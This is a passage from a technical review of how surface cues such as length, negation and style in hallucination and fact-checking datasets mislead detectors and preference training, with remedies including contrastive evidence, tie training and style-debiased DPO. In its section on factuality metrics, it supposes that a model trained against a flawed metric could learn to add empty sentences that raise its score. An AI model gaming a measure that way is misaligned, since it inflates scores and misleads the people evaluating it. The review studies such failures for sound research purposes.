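| HaluEval, question answering | 0.973 | Length: false answers average 11.2 words, true ones 2.3 |
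| MedHallu, medical questions | 0.821 | Partly length, which gives 0.710 alone |
| TruthfulQA, two answers | 0.715 | Mostly negation |
| FEVER, claims only | 0.578 | Not broken down |
| VitaminC, claims only | 0.550 | Slightly, length |

The two highest scores are for datasets with false answers written by language models. Neither dataset was made by subtly editing longer texts, so carefully edited pairs should have fewer surface cues. TurnTrout found that on HaluEval, simply calling every answer longer than 27 characters false is 93.3% accurate.

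Negation suggests that a claim is false in FEVER, but that an answer is true in TruthfulQA. A quarter of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. A model that had learned FEVER's cue would therefore tend to reject true answers in TruthfulQA. The cue has some basis in TruthfulQA because, as Namjoo and colleagues point out, the questions are about common misconceptions, and "no" is often the right reply to one.

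A low score on such a test doesn't prove that a dataset is free of surface cues. The six features scored only 0.578 on FEVER, although RoBERTa could label most of the claims correctly from their wording. RoBERTa's knowledge probably explains some of that difference, but the list of negation words also leaves out "failed", "refused" and "unable", which were among FEVER's strongest cues.

### A baseline that needs the right answer

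Hussain and Kantarcioglu make the much broader claim, in their May 2026 preprint *PARALLAX*, that cues of this kind explain a substantial part of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, mainly using the model Llama 3.3 70B. As a control, they measured how many words the false answer shares with the correct one, giving rare words more weight. This text-similarity score had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They concluded that a method with a similar AUROC was probably detecting differences in wording.

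The control compares the false answer with the reference answer, which a checker in ordinary use doesn't have, so it is not a text-only baseline in the usual sense. The formula also gives only one similarity score for each pair of answers, and it is unclear from the formula how the two answers get the different scores needed to rank them. The 0.98 is therefore poor evidence that the false answers look false on their own.

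Namjoo and colleagues provide better evidence for the same conclusion about HaluEval, reaching 0.973 from single answers. On MedHallu, their features scored 0.821, compared with 0.71 for the similarity score, so the preprint may understate the problem there.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu seem to overlook wording cues entirely in HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields. They treat it as one of two datasets where the answers are freely written and detectors can't exploit differences in wording. But Namjoo and colleagues report that 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test items are copied word for word from HaluEval, and that their six features score 0.971 on those items. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, although a diagram in their preprint shows about 0.5. Two of the methods they consider reliable scored 0.91 on this dataset, but much of that could come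 from answer length.

The preprint also has limited relevance to fine-tuning. Most of its methods either probe a model's internal states or compute scores from its outputs. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the results can't show what a model learns from training on altered passages.

One of the probes did learn from altered text. A program altered answers in four ways: it swapped names, corrupted numbers, added or removed negation, and made a fourth kind of change called "boundary violation". The probe then learned from the difference between the model's internal states for the original and altered answers. These are its AUROCs on TruthfulQA and on RAGTruth, a set of answers that models wrote from supplied documents and experts checked for errors:

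| Alterations used in training | RAGTruth | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| Numbers | 0.531 | 0.651 |
| Negation | 0.538 | 0.665 |
| Boundary violation | 0.529 | 0.659 |
| All four | 0.571 | 0.710 |

Training the probe on all four kinds helped slightly. But the preprint's main table lists its TruthfulQA score as 0.54, while another table lists it as 0.710, and the preprint doesn't explain the difference. The RAGTruth score, which is more useful because the errors are natural, is 0.57 in both tables, little better than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that no method beat chance on RAGTruth by a statistically significant margin. They also say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but their table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78.

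The RAGTruth result suggests that training on simple alterations barely transferred to natural errors, but it doesn't show that surface cues were the reason. Most methods that never used altered text also scored close to 0.5 on RAGTruth, so the model's internal states may have contained little information about those errors.

One detector in the preprint, SAPLMA, failed to use answer length as a cue. This probe, trained on a single layer of the model, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, where answer length alone predicts nearly every label.

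### Changing the style and keeping the facts

Researchers can test whether a model uses a cue by changing either the cue or the facts and keeping the other the same. Goyal and Durrett's checker failed a test that changed the cue, because it mistook correct synonyms for errors. The checkers in HalluPeer passed another such test, as their scores hardly changed when a different model inserted the errors.

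*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, tests less directly whether models compare the options to find the odd one out. It argues that if they did, capable models should do better with five or six options than with two. Nearly all models did better with two, so the paper concludes that earlier scores were probably valid. The result rules out heavy use of this trick but not moderate use, because questions with two options are also easier to guess. The models also had no training on TruthfulQA, whereas a checker trained on a dataset has ample opportunity to learn its cues.

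Schuster and colleagues tested trained models on claims and evidence from FEVER. They wrote a new claim and new evidence for each original pair, so that every sentence would appear equally often with the labels "supported" and "refuted". For example, one original claim said that Stanley Williams spent his whole life in Cuba, and its evidence said that he had belonged to a street gang in Los Angeles. The researchers added evidence that he never left Cuba and a claim that he moved to California at 15. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives two supported cases and two refuted ones, so a model that uses only the claim can get no more than 50% right.

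Three models that had scored 81–86% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims scored 56–59% on the new cases. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports a similar fall for BERT, from 85.6% to 55.1%. People had little trouble with the new cases. Two annotators who checked a sample agreed with the labels 94% of the time.

The models had clearly not learned to compare claims with evidence reliably, but phrases such as "did not" may explain only part of the fall in accuracy. Much of the new evidence is untrue. One item says the English actor Tim Roth is American, and a model that had learned his nationality in training might have relied on that instead of the evidence. Schuster and colleagues also trained BERT with extra weight on examples that went against the usual pattern, so that the telltale phrases no longer predicted the label. Its accuracy on the new cases rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%.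 So BERT must have had other problems too, unless it could still use cues that the weighting didn't remove.

Namjoo and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2026. Without changing the parameters of nine small language models, they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations of TruthfulQA's true and false answers. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new questions about misconceptions, with the cues reversed so that the false answers were long and hedged and opened with a negation, while the true ones were short and positive. For instance, the true answer about juice cleanses is that healthy organs remove toxins without a special diet, while the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice".

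They repeated the training on a smaller version of TruthfulQA, without many of the pairs in which the cues were strongest. Here are the results for some of the models, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model | Cues reversed, full training set | Cues reversed, reduced training set | Ordinary wording, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
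| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% |
| ModernBERT | 61.8% | 73.3% | 53.4% |
| Six surface features only | 0% | 0% | 59.5% |

With Llama 3.2, the classifier chose the false answer almost three times out of four. Removing the pairs with strong cues from the training data raised its score by 18 points on the same questions, while removing the same number of pairs at random didn't help, which shows that the classifier had learned to use the cues. Some of the reversed answers are contorted, and an automatic check warned that rewording may have changed the meaning of 40 of them, but these flaws can't explain the improvement because the questions stayed the same.

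Reducing the training set significantly improved the scores of five of the nine models, while the other four, including Qwen2.5 1.5B, showed no significant change. The last column gives results for another 131 questions, on neutral subjects and with no instruction to reverse any cues. On these, reducing the training set made no significant difference to any model's score. The ordinary test alone would not have shown which classifiers relied on cues. How far this applies to fine-tuning is uncertain, because changing all of a model's parameters gives it more ways to learn both cues and facts.

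Models that learn from preferences have a similar weakness. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on answers that differed subtly in content and also varied in style. Even the best struggled to beat random guessing when the style was misleading. Models trained with DPO did better than those trained as classifiers, which is mildly encouraging for text-generating models trained on pairs. But *RM-Bench* didn't train any models on altered passages, so it can't show how much a model would rely on style if its training pairs differed by only one word.

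### Harmless edits that change the score

Researchers use automatic checkers to measure whether text is consistent with its source, so a checker that relies on surface cues can also distort their results. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six such checkers in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, including QuestEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck (trained on synthetic data), and the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini.

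They first trained a small classifier to predict human judgements from surface features alone, and used it to sort summaries into easy, medium and hard. Every measure did worse on the hard summaries. This could be because the measures relied on surface features, or because summaries without obvious clues are harder to judge.

Their next test compared real corrections with harmless edits. People had corrected the errors in a set of summaries with as few changes as possible, and GPT-4 had reworded or simplified the summaries without correcting them. A good measure's score should rise after a correction and stay the same after a harmless edit. Several measures changed more after the harmless edits than after the corrections. QuestEval scores did not meaningfully improve when people corrected the errors, which is another reason for caution about the small gains that Cao and Wang measured with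 it.

Rewording a summary with negation also often lowered its scores from MiniCheck and another specialised checker, UniEval, even though the meaning stayed much the same. For example, one summary said that an author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the edited version said that the author did not realise the test was not on that day.

Ramprasad and Wallace also raised the scores of several measures by adding sentences with no real content to a summary. For some measures, the increase was often larger than the difference between a less accurate summarisation model and a more accurate one. If a developer used such a measure to choose the better text in each training pair, a model trained on those pairs could learn to add empty sentences.

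GPT-4o-mini resisted these manipulations best, but it seems to have sometimes judged text by what it already knew instead of by the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it articles containing deliberately false information, each with one summary that agreed with the article and one that was true but contradicted it. Its task was to judge agreement with the article, yet it scored the true summary higher in 3.1% of cases. With accurate articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases. The wording of the summaries can't easily explain this difference.

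## How can the training be designed so that cues do not help?

A surface cue reduces the training loss only if it predicts the label, so most remedies are meant to remove that correlation from the data. Each remedy below removes it for only some cues.

### The same sentence with both labels

If the same sentence is paired with one document that supports it and another that contradicts it, a model cannot predict the label from the sentence alone. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) uses Wikipedia's edit history to build a dataset, VitaminC, on this principle. For example, an editor changed the estimated population of Beaverton, Oregon, from 86,205 to 91,757. The old sentence contradicts the claim that more than 90,000 people live there and the new one supports it, although only the number differs.

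Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found that 35% of the edits changed a fact. For each of these, they tried to write one claim that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. They were told to avoid copying exact phrases, so that a checker couldn't succeed by matching words. The dataset also has a synthetic part based on FEVER, for which other annotators edited the evidence for a claim until the claim's label flipped.

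A predictor trained on the claims alone scored 50% on the part built from real edits, the same as always answering "supported". On FEVER, the wording of the claims had given away many of the labels. (Namjoo and colleagues' six features later did slightly better than chance on VitaminC's claims, so a faint trace remains.)

Schuster and colleagues then trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on several mixtures of data. The adversarial claims in the table come from a contest to defeat models trained on FEVER. The inference test, ANLI, contains sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. Guessing would score about 33% on it. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims for which the model's verdict changed when the evidence did.

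| Training data | FEVER's own test | Adversarial claims | Adversarial inference | Verdict changes with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5% | 72.6% | 36.0% | 64.6% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 96.8% | 70.0% | 37.7% | 70.4% |
| VitaminC | 76.0% | 82.5% | 42.7% | 89.6% |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 96.1% | 80.9% | 40.3% | 90.9% |

The paper summarises its gains as 10% on adversarial fact verification and 6% on adversarial inference. These are percentage-point gains for the model trained on VitaminC alone, which did poorly on FEVER's own test. The mixture in the last row keeps most of the benefit without that loss. Adding MNLI instead of VitaminC didn't help with the adversarial claims, so more data alone doesn't explain the benefit. The last column is weaker evidence, because VitaminC's synthetic part trains a model on the same kind of edited evidence.

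An altered pair is enough for this design. Each version of the Jobs sentence, 1985 and 1988, can appear once with a source containing 1985 and once with a copy of that source changed to 1988, so that neither the claim nor the source predicts the label by itself.

The combination of a claim and its source can still contain a cue. If one language model wrote both the altered claim and the altered source, a checker could learn to accept a claim whenever its style matches the source's. VitaminC has a mild version of this problem because its claims share slightly more word pairs with evidence that supports them than with evidence that refutes them.

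The design also teaches only source consistency, so it offers nothing to a checker or writer that has to work from memory.

### Putting both versions through the same process

When there is no source to check against, the true and false texts have to be alike. In LLM-Oasis, GPT-4 writes the false passage and also paraphrases the true one. Scirè and colleagues did this so that checkers would not benefit from passages they had seen in training or could retrieve word for word from Wikipedia. If the true texts were exact copies of Wikipedia, a checker could treat familiar wording as a sign of truth.

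Their two texts still have slightly different histories. Following the prompt, GPT-4 writes the true text from a list of claims, then writes the false text from the claims and the finished true text. The false text is therefore one more rewrite away from Wikipedia, which might be why it is a few tokens longer on average. It would be cleaner to send GPT-4 two separate requests, one with the correct list of claims and one with the altered list, using identical instructions that don't mention an error. The altered claim could still contain a cue, for instance if GPT-4 tends to replace a country with its neighbour.

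Independent rewriting makes preference training noisier, because the two passages in each pair then differ throughout and their style no longer cancels out. The differences should average out over thousands of pairs, but the model probably needs more pairs to learn the same facts. Rewriting also introduces mistakes. The linguists who checked LLM-Oasis rejected about a tenth of its true texts, and in an unchecked training set those would all be labeled "true".

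### Matching length

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, controlled one cue directly. They had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each of about 4,000 questions, and an automatic fact-checker, VeriScore, compared the claims in each answer with Google search results. For each question, they took the two answers that differed most in the share of supported claims, provided that the difference was more than 10 percentage points and that the lengths $l_c$ (chosen) and $l_r$ (rejected) satisfied

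$$\left|1-\frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1 .$$

Without the length condition, the chosen answer would usually be the shorter one, because leaving out false statements shortens a text. DPO could then train the model to write less.

The averages over six benchmarks suggest that it didn't. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers to those of the original Llama:

| Model | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
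|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuned on its own most accurate answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| The same, then DPO on length-matched pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

DPO raised both accuracy and the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o judged the answers to be worse, possibly because they were less relevant. When Chen and colleagues rewarded accuracy and detail with a different training method, the models increasingly made true statements that didn't answer the question. Asked who Leon Wildes is, one model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance brought the preference rate back above 50%. Relevance, as well as length, therefore varied with accuracy.

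Their main comparison has no version without the length rule, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed. Length could also still predict the label perfectly under this rule, since every pair would pass if every chosen answer were 5% shorter than its partner. Also requiring the chosen answer to be longer as often as it is shorter would prevent this. For altered passages, swapping a single year usually meets both requirements, but adding "a former boxer" after Klitschko's name doesn't, unless the true version gains a supported detail of similar length.

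### When the rejected text is the model's own answer

Using a model's own errors as the rejected texts avoids the traces that a program leaves when it inserts errors. The chosen texts can still introduce a cue, depending on their source. If each is another of the model's drafts, it is similar in style to the rejected text, apart from differences like length that come with accuracy. If the chosen texts are reference answers by a person or a stronger model, they consistently differ in style from the rejected texts.

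*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) measured how large that difference can be. It used reference answers as the chosen texts and a trained Llama's own answers as the rejected ones. In one of its two datasets, the rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs, and on average it was 2 to 3.5 times as long. Many of the rejected answers were correct.

### What the first step of training learns

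A consistent difference in style matters from the very start of DPO. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, show this for a simplified model that scores a text by a weighted sum of its features. Some features concern what matters, such as whether the year is right, and others concern style. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the chosen text's features minus the rejected text's. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

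$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Delta\phi .$$

At the start, the margin $m$ is 0 for every pair, so $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is one half and the average gradient is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb E[\Delta\phi].$$

The first step therefore changes the weight of every feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected texts. If the correct passages are five words shorter on average, the step favours shorter text, even if length has nothing to do with truth. Moya and colleagues prove that later steps generally don't undo this, as long as the margins stay small. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because the average difference stays the same.

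A model can learn to use a style feature even if its average is the same in the correct and altered texts, so balancing averages isn't enough. Suppose the correct text tends to be longer than the altered one when the error is obvious and shorter when the error is subtle. A model that detects factual errors will have a large margin on the obvious errors and a small one on the subtle errors. Favouring shorter texts then helps more on the subtle errors than it hurts on the obvious ones, so the model learns to favour them.

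Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good texts that differ in style and randomly labels one text in each pair "chosen". With altered passages, a tie could consist of the original Jobs sentence and a faithful paraphrase. Favouring one style raises the average loss on such pairs. If the model prefers that style with $\beta m = 1$, its loss is 0.31 when the random label agrees and 1.31 when it doesn't, an average of 0.81. With no preference, the loss is 0.69. In the simplest case, where the ties vary in style as much as the ordinary pairs do, the weight on style falls to at most $1-t$ of its previous size when ties make up a share $t$ of the data.

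Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Features such as lobby size and number of employees had no effect on which was better, but they correlated with quality in the training data.

| Training | Same correlation as in training | Correlation weakened | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
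| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

This is a large improvement, but the researchers had defined which features mattered, so they could easily tell which hotels were equally good. A discussion under the post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* points out that training on ties can't improve a model beyond the measure used to judge two answers equal. For altered passages, that measure is the check that a paraphrase is faithful. If that check misses a changed date, the tie trains the model to ignore the error.

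Tied pairs may also reduce task performance. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss in machine translation and summarisation, and two variants of DPO that avoid it by assigning ties their own probability. The hotel experiment showed no such loss.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) considers which ties to use when only some can be included. Training on a tie where the model already has no preference changes nothing on average, so the useful ties are those where the model still favours one style. The paper creates candidate ties by changing the style of the preferred answer while roughly preserving what makes it good. Correct passages could be restyled in the same way.

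### Reversing the pairs that differ only in style

Style-debiased DPO selects ties from existing pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara wanted a model to answer questions from memory about texts it had recently learned. They trained Llama 3 8B on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about the 265 articles used in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They then built 52,582 pairs, each with a reference answer as the chosen text and the trained model's answer as the rejected one.

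GPT-5 mini judged that about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually right. In one example, the question is how a character reacts to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. Both answers give the same option, that its grandeur feels hollow without living people, but the chosen answer has 76 words and the rejected one has 116. Ordinary DPO would make the model less likely to give its own correct answer.

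Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the rejected answer is wrong. Those pairs train as usual. In the others, the method swaps chosen and rejected, and multiplies the loss by

$$w=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $c=1$ for a pair with a factual difference and $c=0$ for one that differs only in style, the loss for a pair is

$$L = c\,[-\log\sigma(\beta m)] + (1-c)\,w\,[-\log\sigma(-\beta m)].$$

Yamamoto and Kawahara illustrate this with five pairs. Two differ in fact and style, and three only in style. Each pair pushes the model one unit towards the chosen style, and the two factual pairs also push it one unit towards the right facts. Here $p=2/5$, so $w=2/3$. The table compares their method with other ways to treat the three style-only pairs at the first step of training:

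| Treatment of the style-only pairs | Push towards the chosen style | Push towards the right facts |
|---|---|---|
| Train as usual | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Drop them | 2 | 2 |
| Label them at random, as in tie training | 2 + 0 = 2, on average | 2 |
| Reverse them with weight 2/3 | 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 | 2 |

Dropping the style-only pairs isn't enough because the factual pairs also differ in style. The same cancellation works for any $N$ pairs, since $Np - wN(1-p) = 0$.

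The proof assumes that the margin is the sum of a factual part and a style part, and that the style part is the same for every pair. The second assumption is only roughly true. On the multiple-choice questions, the rejected answers averaged 146 words when they were wrong and 134 when they were right, so reversing the right ones can't exactly cancel the effect of length. The proof also covers only the average gradient at the first step, and it doesn't resolve the second problem Moya and colleagues identify, which is that style varies with the size of the factual difference.

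The method also relies heavily on the judge. GPT-5 mini counted about 11% of the rejected answers as wrong when given only the question and the two answers, and about 33% when also given the article and a stricter scoring rule. That rule multiplies the judge's score by a factor that falls when the rejected answer copies fewer phrases from the article than the chosen one. A rejected answer that scores 0.9 but copies half as much as the chosen one ends up at 0.45, below the cut-off of 0.5, so it counts as wrong. Some of the "factual" pairs may therefore differ mainly in wording.

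The version they trained with also gives more weight to pairs on which the judge was confident, and penalizes the model if a correct rejected answer becomes less likely than it was before training. They had to leave the end-of-answer marker out of the calculation because reversing most of the pairs had taught early models never to end their answers.

These are the scores on QuALITY's four-option questions, answered without the articles. All the DPO runs used the same learning rate, and the scores are for the best saved version:

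| Training after the synthetic text | Accuracy | Average length of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 28 words |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.0% | 15 words at the end of training |
| Ordinary DPO, correct rejected answers dropped | 56.1% | – |
| SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens | 57.3% | 2 words |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 200 words |

The three-point gain depends on stopping training early. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 58.6% halfway through the data but 56.8% at the end.

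The answer lengths in the last column raise a more serious doubt. If training had cancelled the effect of style, the answers should have stayed about the same length, but they grew sevenfold, towards the long style of the rejected answers. The trained model writes out what it remembers of the story before choosing an option, while the untrained model usually just gives a letter. Some or all of the gain could come from writing out the story first. Prompting the untrained model to do the same would help to settle this.

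The second benchmark, AToKE, provides better evidence. It covers facts that have changed, such as which football club Brian Kidd played for. He was at Manchester United from 1967 to 1974, then at Arsenal until 1976. A model has to give the answer that was right for the period it is asked about.

| Model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
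| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.8% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 73.4% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

As expected, ordinary DPO did the most damage where most of the rejected answers were correct. Gemma's answers averaged 10 words both before DPO and after style-debiased DPO, so length can't explain its gain. But each result comes from a single run, and GPT-5 mini both labelled the training pairs and marked the final answers. The method also seems to improve recall of the facts it covers rather than truthfulness in general, since TruthfulQA scores fell by 2 to 3 points in all four experiments that report them.

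None of these pairs contains an altered passage, so the method is untested on altered passages. A set of altered pairs has no style-only pairs to reverse, but a researcher could make some by having the inserting model rewrite true passages without changing the facts. These new pairs would then train the model to prefer the rewritten passage to the original, with weight $p/(1-p)$. Pairing the rewritten true passage directly with the altered one would be simpler, unless the chosen text must keep its original wording.

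Random labels leave the original push towards the chosen style in place, so the ties must hold it back as training continues. Reversed labels can cancel the push, but they push too far the other way if the style-only pairs differ in style more than the factual pairs do. Yamamoto and Kawahara haven't compared the two methods experimentally.

### Seven tests for a new dataset

Dataset makers can rarely be sure which cues they have left in the data, so they need to test for them. Both versions of a passage should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a checker could recognise a test passage as a near-copy of one it has memorised.

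| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline: train a simple predictor on the wording | This predictor finds no cue, though a stronger one might | The wording predicts the label, though the checker may not use it |
| Source withheld: train and test a copy of the checker without the source | The full checker needs the source to do well | The text contains cues, or the model already knows the facts |
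| Source swapped: edit the source so that the right label flips | The verdict depends on the source | The checker relies on the text alone, or on memory |
| Unseen inserting model: have another model make the test errors | The checker doesn't depend on one model's quirks | It does, or the new errors are harder |
| Unseen error type: leave out, say, all wrong dates in training | The checker can find errors it hasn't practised on | It has learned particular kinds of edit |
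| True text rewritten: have the inserting model rephrase correct passages | Machine wording doesn't cause false alarms | The checker treats that wording as an error |
| Natural errors: use mistakes that nobody inserted | The training is useful for errors like these | It isn't, whatever the reason |

The baseline should be given one passage at a time, unlike Hussain and Kantarcioglu's control, which compared each false answer with the correct one. A baseline that uses listed features, such as length and negation, is a reasonable start, but a small neural network trained from scratch can find cues that nobody thought to list.

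The second test should use a second copy of the checker, trained without the source. Deleting the source from a finished checker's input isn't enough, because that checker has never seen such input and might fail for that reason alone. The second copy should score near $(1+k)/2$, where $k$ is the share of the tested facts that the model knows. A score well above that means the text contains cues.

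Swapping the source is the most direct test of whether a checker compares the two texts, and VitaminC's last column shows how to score it. The test also penalises a checker that knows the real answer and ignores the document. Ignoring the document is a fault only if the aim is source consistency.

Passing the fourth test alone proves little, because different models that follow the same instructions, as in HalluPeer, might leave the same marks. Rewriting the true text solves this problem. Someone has to review a sample of the rewrites for errors, because a checker that flags a faulty rewrite is correct.

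The tests need some changes for a model that writes text. After training, the model should give the original passage a higher probability than the altered one, but on average it should give the original and a faithful rewrite equal probability. The last test must count both the false and the correct statements in text the model writes itself.

Natural errors take the most effort to collect, but they can overturn all the earlier results. For example, Schuster and colleagues trained a model on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs made by swapping words and translating back and forth, with labels from people. The model had an F1 score of 93 on PAWS's own test. When they used it to find the Wikipedia edits that changed a fact, its AUROC was 0.72. Simply measuring how much of the sentence had changed gave 0.71, while a model trained on real edits reached 0.92.
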